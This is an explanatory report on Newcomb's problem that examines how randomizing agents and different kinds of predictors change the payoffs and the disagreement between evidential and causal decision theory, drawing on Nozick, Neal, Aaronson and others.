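# Randomizing agents and predictors in Newcomb-like problems

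## Newcomb's problem, the two decision theories and what it is to randomize

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. You pick between two options after someone very good at predicting people has guessed your choice and set your possible winnings based on that guess. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, came up with the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. People have argued about it ever since, mostly assuming that the person choosing doesn't randomize. But if you toss a coin to decide, it's not obvious what a correct prediction of your choice would be, or whether the predictor could make one.

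### The boxes and the money

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside.

The order of events is crucial, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells it out. The predictor examines you and makes its prediction. If it expects you to one-box, it puts the million in the opaque box, and if it expects you to two-box, it leaves the box empty. After that nobody can change the contents. Only then do you sit down to think, for as long as you like. You know all of these rules and you know how good the predictor's record is. You just don't know what it predicted. That leaves four possible payoffs:

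| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is reasonably accurate, most people end up in the top left or bottom right cell, and among them the one-boxers are much richer.

*Scientific American* brought the puzzle to a wide public in 1973. The following year, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* devoted the magazine's mathematics column to Nozick's comments on the readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking only the opaque box and 37 were for taking both. Most of the other writers thought the set-up was impossible, and five suggested cheating.

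### Evidence or effects

Decision theorists have two main ways of working out what to do here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news. You calculate your expected winnings for each act using probabilities conditional on that act. Say the predictor is right with probability R, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

- one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000
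- two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so you should one-box. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy, which gives R = 0.5005. Any higher accuracy favours one-boxing, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Many of Gardner's readers arrived at the same cutoff. It depends only on the ratio of the visible prize to the hidden one. If the hidden prize were ten times the visible one instead of a thousand times, the cutoff would be 0.55.

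Nozick didn't believe people would follow this calculation when the predictor's accuracy was low. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one, although he himself thinks taking both is correct whenever the predictor works by ordinary, non-fantastic means.

The EDT calculation also requires R to be correct given everything you know about yourself. Neal uses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so the 99% figure is useless to her. Everyone, including EDT's supporters, should then tell her to take both boxes.

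Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, treating what is already settled as fixed. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Your act can't change q, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before you chose. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The predictor's accuracy, R, doesn't affect this comparison, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether R is 0.51, 0.9 or 0.9999. Two-boxing is also the only ratifiable option, meaning that it's still best by CDT's standard once you expect to choose it.

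Followers of CDT keep leaving with only $1,000, and Nozick's best argument for siding with them anyway is a medical example. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives people a taste for scholarship. The son would mildly prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing that career would be a sign that he has the gene, so he plays professional baseball instead. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it's hard to disagree, because choosing baseball can't change who his father was. Two-boxers think that leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the mistake as preferring an auspicious act to an efficacious one.

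One-boxers answer that they are the ones who get the million. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people. They can grant that someone who foresaw the problem would be wise to become a one-boxer in advance, and still hold that one-boxing is the wrong act once the boxes are in front of them. So the question of what kind of chooser it is best to be can have a different answer from the question of what to do when the time comes. The same distinction applies in the cases with coins.

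### Leaving the choice to a coin

In game theory, an agent plays a mixed strategy when it chooses probabilities for its acts and leaves the choice among them to chance. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines a drawer full of coins with different known biases, from which you take one and toss it. On his account, the strategy is mixed because you choose to be less certain of your own act than you could be, so someone who just hasn't decided yet isn't playing a mixed strategy.

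Newcomb's problem has only two acts, so one number describes any mixed strategy. That number is p, the probability that you one-box, which this report calls your *odds*. You one-box for certain if p = 1 and two-box for certain if p = 0. The act that results from randomizing is the *outcome*.

According to ordinary decision theory, you gain nothing by tossing a coin to choose between two acts when nobody is predicting you. The expected value of the toss is a weighted average of the values of the two acts, so it can't exceed the value of the better one. The toss is as good as the better act only when the two are equally good, and then it is permitted but not required.

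That argument assumes that the two acts are worth the same whichever coin you take from the drawer. A predictor who learns which coin you have can make this assumption false by filling the box for some coins and leaving it empty for others.

Tossing a coin also limits how accurate the predictor can be. Suppose you decide by tossing a fair coin in private, and the predictor can't foresee how it lands. Whatever it predicts, it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Even if it was right about 90% of other people, it can't be 90% accurate about you, and 50% is below the 50.05% accuracy that the case for one-boxing needs. More generally, if you one-box with probability p, a predictor that can't foresee the toss does best by guessing your likelier act, and is then right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

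Neal shows that allowing only coins biased enough for the predictor to keep a good record doesn't rescue the story either. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it's right 80% of the time. Its predictions are also correct for 80% of the people who end up one-boxing and 80% of those who end up two-boxing, as the standard problem requires.

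Now suppose you have settled on 0.8 yourself. You can deduce that the predictor expects you to one-box. If your coin tells you to one-box, the prediction is certainly correct, and if it tells you to two-box, the prediction is certainly wrong. The chance that the predictor is right about you is still 0.8 overall, but you can't put 0.8 into the EDT sum, because that sum needs the accuracy *given each act*, and those figures are now 1 and 0. This is the philosophy student's situation again, except that here the giveaway is your own decision to randomize. (Nozick avoided all this with an extra rule, under which anyone who randomizes finds the opaque box empty.)

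### What the predictor might know

*How to formalize predictors*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, lists three options for what a predictor finds out about someone who tosses a coin, and each option gives a different problem.

An odds predictor knows the exact probability p that you will one-box, but not what you will end up choosing. If you decide by flipping a fair coin, it knows that p is 50% but not how the coin will land. Such a predictor is more realistic if the agent is a computer program, since anyone who can run the source code might be able to read off the probabilities directly.

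An outcome predictor foresees the act itself, including the result of any randomizing. How hard that is depends on the source of the randomness. A commenter under the LessWrong post points out that an ordinary coin toss depends on the movement of your hand and the air currents, so a being who knew enough physics could predict it. With quantum randomness, the predictor would have to have already seen the universe run to its end. The easiest to predict are tosses that happen in your head, such as Neal's example of one-boxing if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You don't know the answer until you've done the addition, so it feels like a coin toss, but a good enough simulation of your thoughts would get the same result.

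The last option is that the predictor only sees sample runs. It simulates you tossing your coin and sees which act results, but your real coin may land differently. A single run is fairly weak evidence about your odds, since a fair coin and a heavily biased one can both come up heads. With enough runs, the predictor can estimate p as closely as it likes, but never exactly.

The post's author prefers sample runs. He or she thinks an outcome predictor "work[s] too hard" because it has to foresee every source of randomness you might use, and objects to odds predictors because some of their rules for filling the box leave you with no best strategy. Whether that is a reason to drop odds predictors is debatable. One commenter objects that a decision theory could just rank the available options and accept that sometimes none is best.

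### The fill function

All of these predictors fit into one piece of notation. Let F(p) be the probability that the opaque box is full when your odds are p. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call this a dependence function, and they use it for anything that depends on an agent's policy, meaning the agent's rule for acting, which may assign probabilities to acts. For boxes, "fill function" will do. Your average winnings are then

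V(p) = 1,000,000·F(p) + 1,000·(1 − p)

The first term covers the million, which you get whenever it's in the opaque box, because you take that box either way. The second covers the extra thousand, which you get only when you two-box.

The formula assumes that the prediction and the outcome are independent given p. If you already know p, you learn nothing more about the box from seeing how the coin landed. This is true of an odds predictor, and of sample runs in which every run has its own toss. Cooper and colleagues make the same assumption in their set-up.

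Strictly speaking, the average would come out the same without it. Your winnings are a sum of two amounts, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the two amounts are correlated. What independence does settle is how often each of the four payoffs turns up. (In a game where the value of an act depends on what the predictor did, it would change the average as well.)

An outcome predictor shows the difference. It fills the box exactly when your coin is going to say "one-box", which happens with probability p, so F(p) = p. A predictor that simulates you once and copies the result also has F(p) = p. Here is how the two compare when you toss a fair coin:

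| Payoff | Outcome predictor | One sample run |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
| $1,001,000 | never | 25% |
| $0 | never | 25% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 25% |
| Average | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The box always matches your act against the outcome predictor and only half the time against the sample run, yet the average payoff is the same. The outcome predictor also violates Zollman's condition on mixed strategies that the coin must be uncorrelated with the state of the world, because the toss and the contents of the box are perfectly correlated.

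The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did this calculation for any p in a blog post. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, has the predictor fill the box with the same probability p with which you one-box, adds up the payoffs case by case, and gets

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is V(p) with F(p) = p. It is largest at p = 1, so a coin won't get you out of the paradox. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), by Wolpert and Benford, reaches the same place through game theory. In one of their two readings of the problem your move is to set the probabilities of your choices, and if the prediction always matches the choice, the best setting is to one-box for certain.

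An imperfect predictor can have a fill function too. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested learning agents on a small-stakes Newcomb's problem and used a formula that, for accuracy R, comes to

F(p) = (2R − 1)·p + (1 − R)

This is like a predictor that simulates you once with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues describe this mechanism for a predictor that is 75% accurate. With R = 0.9 and the usual amounts, V(p) = 101,000 + 799,000p. Setting p to 0 and 1 gives the two EDT figures, $101,000 and $900,000. The slope falls to zero when R drops to 0.5005, as it should. If you choose by tossing a fair coin, your expected payoff is $500,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy.

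V(p) is the average payoff to people who take one box with probability p. If you could commit to a value of p before the predictor examined you, you would want to maximize V(p). A causal decision theorist already facing the boxes instead treats the probability that the opaque box is full as a fixed number q. Their expected payoff is then 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 whatever F is.

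So far every fill function has been a straight line. Your average winnings then also follow a straight line, so the best odds are always at one end, or anywhere if that line is flat. But a fill function can have other shapes. The LessWrong post mentions an odds predictor that fills the box unless you are certain to two-box. Against that predictor, any p above zero gets you the million, plus $1,000 each time you two-box. One-boxing with odds of 1 in 100 is worth $1,000,990 on average, more than the $1,000,000 you get by one-boxing for certain. Odds of 1 in 1,000 are worth $1,000,999. You can always do slightly better by making p smaller, as long as it stays above zero. At zero the box is empty and you get $1,000.

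## Nozick's rule that anyone who randomizes finds the box empty

Nozick dealt with people who randomize in one sentence, in the first endnote of his 1969 paper. If the being (his word for the predictor) predicts that you will "consciously randomize your choice", it doesn't put the million in the opaque box. His examples are flipping a coin and deciding to do one thing if the next object you happen to see is blue and the other if it isn't.

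You lose the million because the being predicted that you would toss a coin, not because you tossed it. The being doesn't have to predict how the coin will land, only that you're the kind of person who will toss one. In principle, that is no harder than telling one-boxers from two-boxers.

The blue object is a stranger example than the coin. You don't know the odds that the next thing you see will be blue. A being who had studied the room might know exactly what you were about to look at, but it would still leave the box empty. So the rule also covers some choices that the being could predict. Nozick didn't explain in the endnote why he wanted the rule.

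### How later writers retold it

Nozick repeated the rule in Gardner's 1974 column, most of which Nozick wrote. This time the rule appeared in the main text, in brackets. It covered anyone predicted to base their choice "on some random event" and no longer included the word "consciously".

Some readers had written in with tricks for beating the being. One, a magazine editor, imagined someone bringing a device to scan the boxes. Nozick asked what would prevent the being from taking this into account. None of the letters he describes proposes tossing a coin, which would have been a better trick because the being could know everything about you and still not know how a truly random toss will land.

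Popular versions of the problem treat the rule differently. Math Lair's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page on a recreational mathematics site, widens it to anyone who will "avoid making a choice in some manner, such as by flipping a coin". Presumably that includes asking a friend to pick for you. It also implies that tossing a coin isn't choosing, whereas on Zollman's account you choose which coin to toss. Weber State University's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a 2005 class handout, has the same two boxes with the same labels but no rule about coins. It gives the being only two possible predictions, so it's unclear what would happen to someone the being expected to randomize.

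MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* doesn't mention randomizing either, but its predictor fills the box if it expects you to take only that box and leaves it empty "otherwise". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has a similar condition. A predictor who expects you to toss a coin hasn't predicted that you'll take only one box, so Nozick's rule arguably still applies in both versions.

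Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on an explanatory website, credits the rule to Newcomb himself but drops it on the grounds that it "violates algorithm-independence". The article doesn't define this term, which presumably means that your prize should depend on what you choose and not on how you chose it. It suggests instead a predictor that can foresee coin flips, which makes it an outcome predictor.

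Leslie (1991) had already told a story along these lines. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding "as randomly as I could", and has always found a note in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace" who foresaw the choice. (The mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present.)

### The rule as a fill function

The simplest way to write Nozick's rule in terms of odds is F(p) = 1 if p = 1, and F(p) = 0 for any lower p. Only an agent who is certain to one-box can then get the million, so V(p) = 1,000·(1 − p) whenever p is below 1. The table compares this with the outcome predictor, for which F(p) = p.

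| Odds of one-boxing | Average under Nozick's rule | Average with an outcome predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.999 | $1 | $999,001 |
| 0.9 | $100 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If you one-box with probability p = 0.999, you take an empty box 999 times out of 1,000 and collect $1,000 the other time, an average of $1. Under this rule, your average winnings fall steadily as p rises toward 1, then jump to $1 million at p = 1. If you could commit to a value of p in advance, you'd pick 1.

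The rule also removes any reason to follow the coin. Suppose you plan to toss one and are confident that the being predicted this. Then you're also confident that the opaque box is empty. If the coin lands on the side you assigned to taking only that box, following it would get you nothing instead of $1,000, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes.

### Is the rule arbitrary?

Neal calls the rule "an unmotivated restriction" on how people may choose. He compares it to a version of the problem in which the predictor leaves the box empty if you do mathematical reasoning involving logarithms at any point. Everyone would find that odd, and he thinks a penalty for randomizing is just as odd, since people often randomize in ordinary life, for example when playing games.

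But unlike using logarithms, tossing a coin makes you harder to predict. Suppose a fraction f of participants toss fair coins that the predictor can't foresee. It will be wrong about half of them, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 1 − f/2. If 2% of people toss coins, a predictor that never makes a mistake about anyone else is still right only 99% of the time. It can reach 99.9% only if no more than one person in 500 tosses a coin. Nozick thought it was "crucial" for the predictor to be almost certain to be right, so he had a reason to make a rule about coin tossers. Under his rule, "this person will randomize" is itself a prediction that can be correct, so the predictor can keep a near-perfect record however many people toss coins.

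Neal has much less need of the rule, because he is mainly interested in predictors that could exist today. EDT and CDT disagree as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If it predicts 90% of ordinary participants correctly and 2% of people toss coins, its overall accuracy drops to 89.2%, which hardly matters. So he's right that the penalty is pointless when the predictor is only decent, but a predictor that is supposed to be nearly always right does need some protection from coin tosses.

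Even if the predictor has a good overall record, someone who decides by coin doesn't face an ordinary Newcomb problem, because they may be able to work out the prediction from their own odds. Neal considers relaxing his conditions to allow for this. The relaxed version requires only that the prediction has the same overall chance of being right whatever you know about yourself, including your odds. That doesn't give EDT the probability of each prediction given each choice, which it needs.

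Neal doesn't think this comes up much in practice. The usual arguments leave people preferring either one box or two. If some unusual argument left you indifferent, you could pick one, "swayed by some unconscious bias", without flipping a coin. At worst, he says, the discussion won't apply to the rare participant who randomizes for some bizarre reason. This is fairly close to Nozick's position, except that Nozick takes the million away, while Neal leaves the person out of the discussion. Neal makes an exception for predictors that run several unreliable simulations of you, because randomizing can help against them.

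He also takes it as uncontroversial that the predictor may randomize, and says it sometimes has to in order to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Nozick's rule applies only to the person choosing.

### The rule as a deterrent

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, takes the being's rule to be a deterrent against randomizing. He models the problem as a game in which the being fills the box or leaves it empty, and then you choose your probability of taking only that box, without seeing what the being did. You believe that, with some probability b, the being will see the probability you chose and correct the contents before you're paid. It has announced that the box will be full only if you're certain to take just that box, and it loses a point if the final contents break this promise.

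When the being gets its second look, it therefore leaves the box empty for any p below 1. Weber calls this a "forcing strategy" because it rewards only perfect compliance. Two-boxing for certain then beats any mixture by p × $1,000. At p = 0.999, you lose $999 by mixing, which is the gap between $1 and $1,000 in the table. This advantage doesn't depend on b, because the being treats a mixer and a two-boxer the same way. One-boxing for certain does at least as well as two-boxing if b is at least 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes.

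This is probably no longer Newcomb's problem. If the being might change the contents after you choose, your choice might cause the million to appear, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to one-box. Someone who is sure that the contents can't change has b = 0 and takes both boxes, as before.

The deterrent also has a credibility problem. If your probability of one-boxing is 0.999, a being that only wants the contents of the box to match your act should fill it, because leaving it empty would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Weber's being carries out the threat anyway because he scores it on keeping its announced rule, not on matching your act. Elsewhere in the paper, he sets aside a solution in which the being threatens never to fill the box, since it wouldn't want to do this if you did one-box. The same objection applies to a being that cares about matching your act but leaves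 the box empty when you are 99.9% likely to one-box.

Spencer and Wells also ban randomizing in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but because their example doesn't work otherwise. They are two-boxers, but they think that CDT goes wrong in some cases. In one of these, you can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor called the Frustrater expects you to take one of the boxes, it has put $100 in the other. If it expects you to take the envelope, it has put $50 in each box.

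Whatever the prediction, the two boxes contain $100 between them, so by CDT's standard their expected values add up to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the only rational choice, because whichever box you choose will probably be empty.

But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the boxes, and the Frustrater can't foresee the toss, you win $50 on average, which is better than the envelope. In a footnote, Spencer and Wells assume this away, suggesting that perhaps the agent can't randomize, or perhaps the Frustrater is very good at detecting it and "punishes the agent severely". The next footnote considers first deciding whether to rule out the envelope and then choosing between the boxes. They reply that this is a different decision problem, and that the Frustrater might punish that as well.

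Spencer and Wells also need the ban in a second case, the Semi-Frustrater, although they don't repeat it there. You press a black or a white button, and the predictor has put $100 behind the one it expects you not to press. You earn an extra $5 for using your right hand, but the predictor is right about 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. A right-handed press averages about $15 and a left-handed one $50, so they say that you must use your left hand. But if you let a private coin pick the colour, you can press with your right hand and average $55.

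The penalty for randomizing has a clearer purpose here than in Newcomb's problem. Without it, tossing a coin would be better than any of the options on offer, and the argument is about which of those options is best.

### What counts as randomizing

Any version of the rule requires the being to tell randomizing apart from ordinary deciding. Nozick's two wordings give different results in some cases. In Neal's phone-number trick, for example, a person one-boxes if the digits of a phone number add up to an even number. Someone who does this seems to be consciously randomizing, as in the endnote, but a phone number isn't a "random event", as the column requires. A being who looked up the number would know what the person was going to do, and would put the probability of one-boxing at exactly 0 or 1.

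The fill function doesn't quite capture the endnote either, because it depends only on a person's odds, but the endnote penalizes a way of deciding. If the digits come to an even number, then p = 1 and F(p) = 1, so the person gets the million. Under the endnote, they get an empty box.

People who waver are the opposite case. Someone who favours one-boxing but has a 10% chance of changing their mind at the last minute has a 0.9 probability of one-boxing, so the fill function leaves their box empty and they get $100 on average. But they aren't consciously randomizing, so the endnote doesn't apply to them. The being would make its best guess and would probably fill the box.

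Taken literally, the fill function would hardly ever pay out to a human. Everyone has some tiny chance of losing their nerve or grabbing the wrong box, and even a one-in-a-million chance puts p below 1. Ordinary one-boxers keep their million only because Nozick's rule is limited to people who "consciously" randomize. But it can be hard to tell who does. Leslie's narrator, who tries to decide as randomly as possible without any device, probably is consciously randomizing. Neal's indifferent participant, who just picks one, probably isn't, though the two might look exactly the same from the outside. The word is even harder to apply to a language model, whose software draws each word at random whether or not the model has settled on an answer.

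A predictor could avoid the question by looking only at your probability p of one-boxing and filling the box whenever p is, say, at least 0.99. How you made up your mind would no longer matter, and a one-in-a-million chance of taking both boxes by mistake wouldn't lose you the million. But then someone could use a biased coin to one-box with probability 0.99, and get the million for certain and the extra thousand one time in a hundred.

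## A predictor that knows the odds but not the outcome of the toss

Instead of using a cutoff such as 0.99, a predictor that looks only at your odds could follow the rule from *Dude, it's like you read my mind* and fill the box with a probability equal to your probability of one-boxing. Aaronson gives the same proportional rule in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the transcript of a class on free will, when a student asks why you can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. Neal cites the version in Aaronson's 2013 book.

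### Filling the box in proportion to your odds

Your average winnings are again 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). EDT treats your choice of odds as evidence about the box's contents, so each extra percentage point of p is worth $9,990 and EDT recommends p = 1. CDT treats the contents as settled, so each extra point costs you $10 (a 1% chance of leaving the visible $1,000 behind) and CDT recommends p = 0. The two theories disagree as much as they did without the coin.

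The coin changes how often the predictor is right. It predicts one-boxing with probability p, and your coin independently lands on one-boxing with probability p, so the prediction matches your choice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Your odds | Average winnings | Proportional predictor is right | Predictor that guesses your likelier act is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
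| 0.8 | $800,200 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | $200,800 | 68% | 80% |
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Aaronson's predictor has played thousands of times and has never been wrong. A proportional predictor couldn't have that record if many people brought coins. When a commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* raised this, Aaronson replied that the predictor doesn't have to be right every time, because the payoffs still favour p = 1. He's right about the payoffs, but the perfect record was the reason to trust the predictor, so you'd need another reason. A record sorted by odds would do, if it showed that 80% of the people with p = 0.8 coins found the million, 30% of the people with p = 0.3 coins did, and so on.

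Aaronson also thinks that quantum randomness in the brain wouldn't help you. The predictor only needs the probabilities of your choices, and it could calculate those from the quantum state of your brain. He admits that the predictor might have no way to learn that state, since copying an unknown quantum state is physically impossible.

If you try to randomize in your head instead of tossing a coin, your odds may not be what you think they are. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed whether a person would press "f" or "d" next. It was right about 70% of the time, mostly because people alternate too much, and he couldn't beat it himself even though he knew how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50%, but most people who pick "at random" between one box and two probably give an observer better than even odds of guessing their choice.

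### Filling the box above a threshold

Under a threshold rule, the predictor fills the box if p is at least some level θ and otherwise leaves it empty. Going above θ gains you nothing and costs you $10 per percentage point, so EDT recommends p = θ exactly. Your average winnings are then

1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − θ)

which is $1,000,010 when θ is 0.99 and $1,000,500 when θ is 0.5. Setting θ to 1 gives the odds-only form of Nozick's rule and a flat $1,000,000. For any lower threshold, an evidential decision theorist has a reason to bring a coin, which the proportional rule never provides.

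A causal decision theorist still sets p = 0, because a lower p is better whatever the box contains. The predictor knows this and leaves the box empty, so the causal decision theorist gets $1,000.

Neal mentions a scoring rule for predictions that fits a threshold of 0.5. If the predictor can see your coin, you could count a prediction of one-boxing as correct when p is at least 1/2 and a prediction of two-boxing as correct when p is at most 1/2. A predictor can have a perfect record under this rule even if people with fair coins take two full boxes half the time. But at exactly 1/2 either prediction counts as correct, so the predictor could leave your box empty and keep its perfect record. You could avoid this risk by using a coin with p = 0.51, which averages $1,000,490.

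CDT's answer also depends on when you pick the coin. If you pick it before the predictor examines you, your choice affects whether the box is full, and CDT agrees with EDT that you should set p = θ. How early you must pick it for this to hold depends on the predictor's evidence. If the predictor works from your DNA at birth, as in an example from Cooper and colleagues, CDT recommends two-boxing at every moment of your life.

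A sharp threshold also requires the predictor to know p itself. If it only simulates your coin a fixed number of times, its chance of filling the box is a polynomial in p, which can't jump at θ. This limits an attempt to make CDT choose the odds that are best in advance. Cooper and colleagues ask whether causal decision theorists would choose those odds if they suspected that they might be the predictor's simulation. This works for F(p) = p, which the predictor can implement by simulating a single choice. But the approach needs a continuous fill function, and for some problems where that function jumps, no reasonable belief about which copy you are will always make CDT compatible with the best odds.

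### What your odds tell you about the box

So far the only question has been which coin to take. Neal's population, half with odds of 0.8 and half with 0.2, shows what happens when you already have one. The predictor fills the box for the whole 0.8 group and for nobody else. Out of 100 participants, you'd expect this:

| Group | Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 0.8 | Full | 40 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
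| Odds of 0.2 | Empty | 10 people, $0 each | 40 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | | $800,000 | $201,000 |

If you don't know which group you're in, EDT compares $800,000 with $201,000 and recommends taking one box. If you know that your odds are 0.8, you know that the box is full. One box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000, so EDT recommends taking both. If you know that your odds are 0.2, you know that the box is empty, and EDT again recommends taking both.

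You might not know your own odds if you took a coin from Zollman's drawer in the dark, while the predictor could read its label. The groups could also be two kinds of people, where 80% of one kind and 20% of the other end up one-boxing for their own reasons. Neal thinks you'd almost certainly know your group if the predictor sorted people by height or place of birth, but you might well not know it if the predictor used brain volume or gene variants.

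In the language of probability, your odds *screen off* your act from the contents of the box. Before you know your odds, one-boxing is evidence that you're in the 0.8 group, and being in the 0.8 group means that the box is full. Once you know your odds, there's nothing left for your act to tell you, because the only other thing that went into it was the coin, and the predictor never saw the coin land. As a formula:

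P(full | act, p) = P(full | p) = F(p)

The proportional rule works the same way. If the known probability of one-boxing is 0.8, the box is full with probability 0.8 however the coin lands, so taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $801,000. If the predictor foresees the outcome of the toss, the odds no longer screen off the outcome from the box's contents, because the predictor filled the box according to that outcome.

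Two-boxers could try to use this against EDT. They could say that you'd take both boxes whether you learned that you were in the 0.8 group or the 0.2 group, so you should take both without finding out. Neal discusses a version of this argument by Pollock, in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene that you could be tested for, and finds it convincing. Ahmed, a defender of EDT whom Neal quotes, replies that you face different problems before and after the test, because your act is evidence about what's in the box only as long as you don't know the result.

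The table shows how both can be right about the facts. In each row, two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers, but most of the one-boxers are in the row with the full boxes. A causal decision theorist will say one-boxing doesn't move you into that row. This is just the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem, and I don't think the coins help either side.

EDT recommends two-boxing only when you're very sure of your odds. It recommends one-boxing whenever one-boxing makes a full box more likely than two-boxing does by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. Suppose you're 99% sure that you're in the 0.8 group. Then the expected value under EDT is about $997,500 for one-boxing and $962,200 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. Your doubt has to fall below roughly 1 in 3,750 before it recommends taking both boxes.

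### Two conditions on the predictor's accuracy

Neal states the requirement that the predictor's accuracy, R, applies to you in particular as a strong condition, and his relaxed version of it as a weaker one:

- **Condition (k):** given everything you know *and the act you choose*, the prediction is correct with probability R, whichever act it is.
- **Condition (k′):** given everything you know, the prediction is correct with probability R.

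For someone who knows that their odds are 0.8, the predictor's accuracy is 1 given one act and 0 given the other, so (k) fails. But the overall accuracy is 0.8, so (k′) holds, as it does for the other group. If the predictor used the proportional rule on the same people, (k′) would hold with R = 0.68.

An odds predictor can satisfy (k) for someone who knows their odds and really is tossing a coin only if R is 1/2. Let f be the probability that the box is full given your odds. This probability is the same however the coin lands, so the prediction is correct with probability f if you one-box and 1 − f if you two-box. Both can equal R only if R is 1/2. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* shows more formally that if a predictor is equally accurate for both acts, with accuracy above 1/2, your act can be independent of the prediction only if you're certain what you'll do.

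Condition (k′) can be satisfied, but only with certain coins. If the predictor guesses your likelier act and R is 0.8, p has to be 0.8 or 0.2. A fair coin would lower the predictor's accuracy about you to 0.5. So if an evidential decision theorist responds to a threshold of 0.5 by setting p = 0.5, the problem no longer meets (k′).

Suppose you choose only between the two permitted coins. The 0.8 coin comes with a full box and averages $1,000,200, while the 0.2 coin comes with an empty one and averages $800. But for any fixed contents, the 0.2 coin averages $600 more, because you pick up the visible $1,000 more often. EDT therefore recommends the 0.8 coin and CDT the 0.2 coin. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, except that you choose between coins and the predictor always predicts your coin correctly.

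### The tickle defence

Philosophers have used screening off to defend EDT in problems without coins. The standard example has the same structure as Nozick's story about the inherited disease: a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple application of EDT, Susan, who enjoys smoking, should not smoke, but nearly everyone thinks she should. The tickle defence is that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Susan can notice the craving before she decides, and smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke.

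*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes how Ellery Eells extended this to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. Something must cause both your choice and the prediction. Eells assumed that this common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. If you know your own beliefs and desires, you already have all the evidence about the box that your choice could give you, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

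Neal objects that in Newcomb's problem everyone has the same relevant beliefs and desires, since they all know the rules and want the money. If some take one box and others take two, they must reason differently. He makes up a matching version of the smoking story, in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts. People with the lesion differ only in tending to use a decision rule that leads them to smoke, so there is no craving to notice in advance.

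Eells ruled this out, arguing that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people who have thought carefully about decision rules have disagreed for decades, so some of them must be making mistakes. And if every participant were perfectly rational, they'd all choose the same way, and predicting their choices would be trivial.

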